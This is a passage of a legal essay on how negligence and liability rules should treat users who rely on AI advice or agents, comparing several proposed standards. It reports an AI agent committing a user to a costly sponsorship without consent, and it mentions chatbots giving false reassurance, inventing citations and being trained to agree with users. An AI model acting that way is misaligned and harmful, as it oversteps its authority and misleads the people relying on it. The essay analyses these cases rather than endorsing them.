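A person can receive too much of the blame and still deserve some of it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin presents her as taking the blame for the system's failings, because people lose concentration when they watch a mostly reliable machine. But she had also chosen to stream a television show.

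*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers the most detailed rule for deciding when the user's fault should count. Under its proposed "Reasonable Agent Standard", a developer has taken reasonable care if its system gets confirmation before any high-risk action, shows how uncertain its recommendations are and where they come from, and periodically checks that it is still pursuing what the user wanted. The company must also keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and any gaps in them count against it.

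One of Yao's cases shows the purpose of the confirmation feature. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Yao's approach, a general request for meetings should not authorise a payment of that size, so much of the fault lies with whoever built an agent that could commit him without asking.

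Ruth's case falls into another of Yao's categories, in which the AI system supplies the plan and a person carries it out. Yao starts from the duty of a professional who relies on a consultant, such as a physician who follows a radiologist's reading. The physician must question the advice only to the extent that the consultant has disclosed how certain it is and what it is based on. By analogy, a company that presents a wrong answer with false certainty should bear the loss, but a user who ignores clear warnings and prompts to verify should share it. Ruth saw no such warnings, so this approach would probably protect most of her claim.

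The analogy is weaker for lay people, because a physician who learns that a reading is uncertain knows what to do next. In Villavicencio's experiment, people who saw uncertainty scores for each step of the reasoning checked less than people who saw none. A company could therefore satisfy Yao's transparency requirement without making its users safer and then blame them for ignoring the scores. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the standard, and that people may click through confirmations out of habit or find uncertainty displays overwhelming.

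Companies would object that every useful product invites reliance, so if "invited reliance" were enough to defeat the defence, they would lose it in every case and have to compensate users who ignored plain warnings. They might respond by refusing more questions, which would hurt people who have nobody else to ask.

Supporters can narrow the rule to specific design choices. A company might lose the defence if it trained the model to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, left out a warning it had good reason to include, or advertised the product for the task that went wrong. It would keep the defence against a user who had read that the wall might carry the joists. Users would still have reason to be careful for their own safety.

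Even a broad ban on the defence would leave a gap, because Yao's approach rests partly on negligent misrepresentation, where the claimant must still prove justified reliance. Lawmakers would have to change both rules to close it.

### Fix the duty in advance

A legislature or public body could instead publish a list of steps and provide that anyone who follows them has taken enough care. The list might include having a competent person inspect a wall before removing it, asking a pharmacist before changing a dose, calling a nurse line about new or worsening symptoms, and reading every decision cited in a court paper. Users would know in advance which steps were enough, and their defence wouldn't depend on how a jury felt about chatbots.

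Nobody seems to have proposed such a list for ordinary users, but the idea is familiar for companies. Htin wants courts to treat compliance with any widely recognised safety standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. According to Htin, a Texas statute already protects developers who follow the risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST. The nearest model for ordinary people is probably Britain's Highway Code. A driver who breaks one of its rules isn't automatically liable, but either side in a lawsuit can use the driver's compliance or breach as evidence. The government revises the code regularly.

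Recent proposals for AI statutes focus on companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill exempts end users from this liability and bars developers from relying on liability waivers. It leaves ordinary negligence law in place, so Ruth's friend could still sue her. The new rule would not apply to the fallen ceiling because the harm was not catastrophic.

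Dickinson's criticism of early statutes applies strongly to a list of checks. A list drafted in 2023 might have told people to check with a second chatbot, although models often make the same mistakes. It might also have required checks that better systems have since made pointless. People could complete every step without thinking, and a company could point to any step they had missed. American courts normally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care but not conclusive proof, so the legislature would have to state that completing the list was sufficient.

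Much of this criticism no longer applies if the steps describe the task, not the technology. Someone has to check the joists before a wall is removed, whether the advice came from a chatbot, a book or a relative, and that will probably still be true in 2036. Such a rule is also general in Dickinson's sense. The approach works best for building work and court filings, where the right check is well known. It works less well for symptoms, because patients often can't tell which entry on the list applies.

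### Relying on a system that has passed a safety test

Users might not need a list if they knew that the system was safe enough. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes a test for when a company should be liable for its AI. An AI system would count as negligent if it caused injuries more often than the combined rate for people and AI systems doing the same kind of task. Comparing AI only with people would set too low a bar for tasks that machines do better, and there are often too few comparable systems to compare AI only with other AI.

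Suppose, with invented figures, that homeowners ask about 100,000 walls a year. People judge 80,000 of them and get 400 wrong, a rate of 0.5%. An AI system judges the other 20,000 and gets 80 wrong, a rate of 0.4%. The system passes because its error rate is below the combined rate of 0.48%. The standard becomes stricter as better systems come into use. If a rival with an error rate of 0.1% judged 40,000 of the walls, the first system judged another 40,000 and people judged the remaining 20,000, the combined rate would fall to 0.3% and the first system would fail.

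Diamantis designed the test for corporations, so it leaves open whether a user may rely on a system that passes. The wall example suggests that passing is not enough. At an error rate of 0.4%, an engineer's visit costs $500 and prevents $540 of expected loss, so a careful homeowner would just about pay for it. The user's duty depends on whether a further check is worth its cost, but the test shows only that the system does better than the average adviser, and many of those advisers may be amateurs who guess.

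A system can also pass on average while doing poorly in the cases that matter. It might be excellent with floor plans but poor with photographs of plaster. A user who knew only the overall result could reasonably be less suspicious, but would still have to notice that this wall was unusual.

A passing test result should count for more when the user has no better check available. A parent with a feverish child at night who follows a system known to outperform the other advice available has probably done what a careful person would do. Publishing the results would help both sides, since a user can't claim to have relied on results that nobody could see. But if the system passed and the user was careful, an injured bystander would have no claim based on either the system's performance or the user's conduct.

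### The American Law Institute's drafts

The American Law Institute, which writes the *Restatement*, began a project on AI in 2024. According to its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers bodily injury and property damage but not defamation. It would therefore cover Ruth's wall and the patient's illness but not the false accusations that concern Lidsky and Daves. Its reporters, who lead the drafting, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, who also worked on the RAND report about developers' duties.

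The project has published nothing on users so far. In a May 2026 podcast interview, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Geistfeld said the drafters were leaving users' liability for harming others to "round two". The first round deals with the companies that provide AI systems. The project's advisers were scheduled to discuss a draft on 26 June 2026, but the American Law Institute shows its drafts only to members and project participants, so anything they contain about a user's own carelessness is not public.

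The project's method suggests that it may end up with the ordinary standard for users, adjusted for the circumstances. Geistfeld said that the drafters apply existing doctrine to new facts and don't invent rules, because courts would have no reason to defer to them. He expects the whole project to take at least a decade, though judges may cite preliminary drafts before then.

### Three users under the five proposals

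The proposals give different results in the same three cases. In the first, Ruth removes the wall without calling an engineer and injures her friend and herself. In the second, a patient stays at home because a chatbot keeps reassuring him. Scott Winters alleges that this happened to him after emergency staff had examined him. In the third, a litigant without a lawyer files a paper citing invented court decisions. The table applies each proposal without the concessions described above, on the assumption that the chatbot company owed a duty and that its design was at fault.

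| Proposal | The wall | The patient who stays at home | The self-represented litigant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary standard | Ruth is careless. She owes her friend damages and loses part of her own claim. | A jury could go either way, and any reduction is probably modest. | Careless, usually with a light penalty |
| Compulsory checking | Careless, whatever the check cost | Careless, if dizziness counts as high-stakes | Careless, with much the same penalty |
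| Lower standard for consumers | Probably not careless, so her friend can recover only from the company | Not careless, so he recovers in full | Probably excused, so the opponent bears the wasted costs |
| No user-fault defence for the company | She still owes her friend damages, but recovers in full for her wrist. | He recovers in full. | No change, because the company isn't a party |
| Fixed list of steps | Careless, because nobody competent inspected the wall | Depends on whether the earlier examination satisfies the list | Careless, unless they looked up every citation |

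The result for the litigant is nearly the same under every proposal except the lower standard. Looking up a citation takes almost no effort and no training, so the other proposals all treat skipping it as careless. The lower standard also gives the least attractive result, because the innocent opponent bears the loss from the mistake.

In the wall case, the friend's claim against Ruth fails only under the lower standard. Ruth's own claim against the company depends mostly on whether the company may use her carelessness as a defense. Limiting the lower standard to users' claims against companies would restore the friend's claim against her. Ruth would again count as careless if the standard excused users only for failing to do what laymen can't do.

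The patient's result varies most. Suppose he loses $1 million, and a jury would put 30% of the fault on him under the ordinary standard and 60% under compulsory checking. He would recover $700,000 under the ordinary standard. Under compulsory checking, he would recover $400,000 in California and nothing in a state with a 51% bar. Under the lower standard or the ban on the defence, he would recover the full $1 million. Under a fixed list, his result could depend entirely on whether an examination several weeks earlier still counts, a question the drafters would probably not have considered.

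The presumption in favour of checking would help the user, because he could rebut it by showing that a layman would not have recognised the danger. But he would still have to persuade a jury of that, with much the same evidence as under the ordinary standard.
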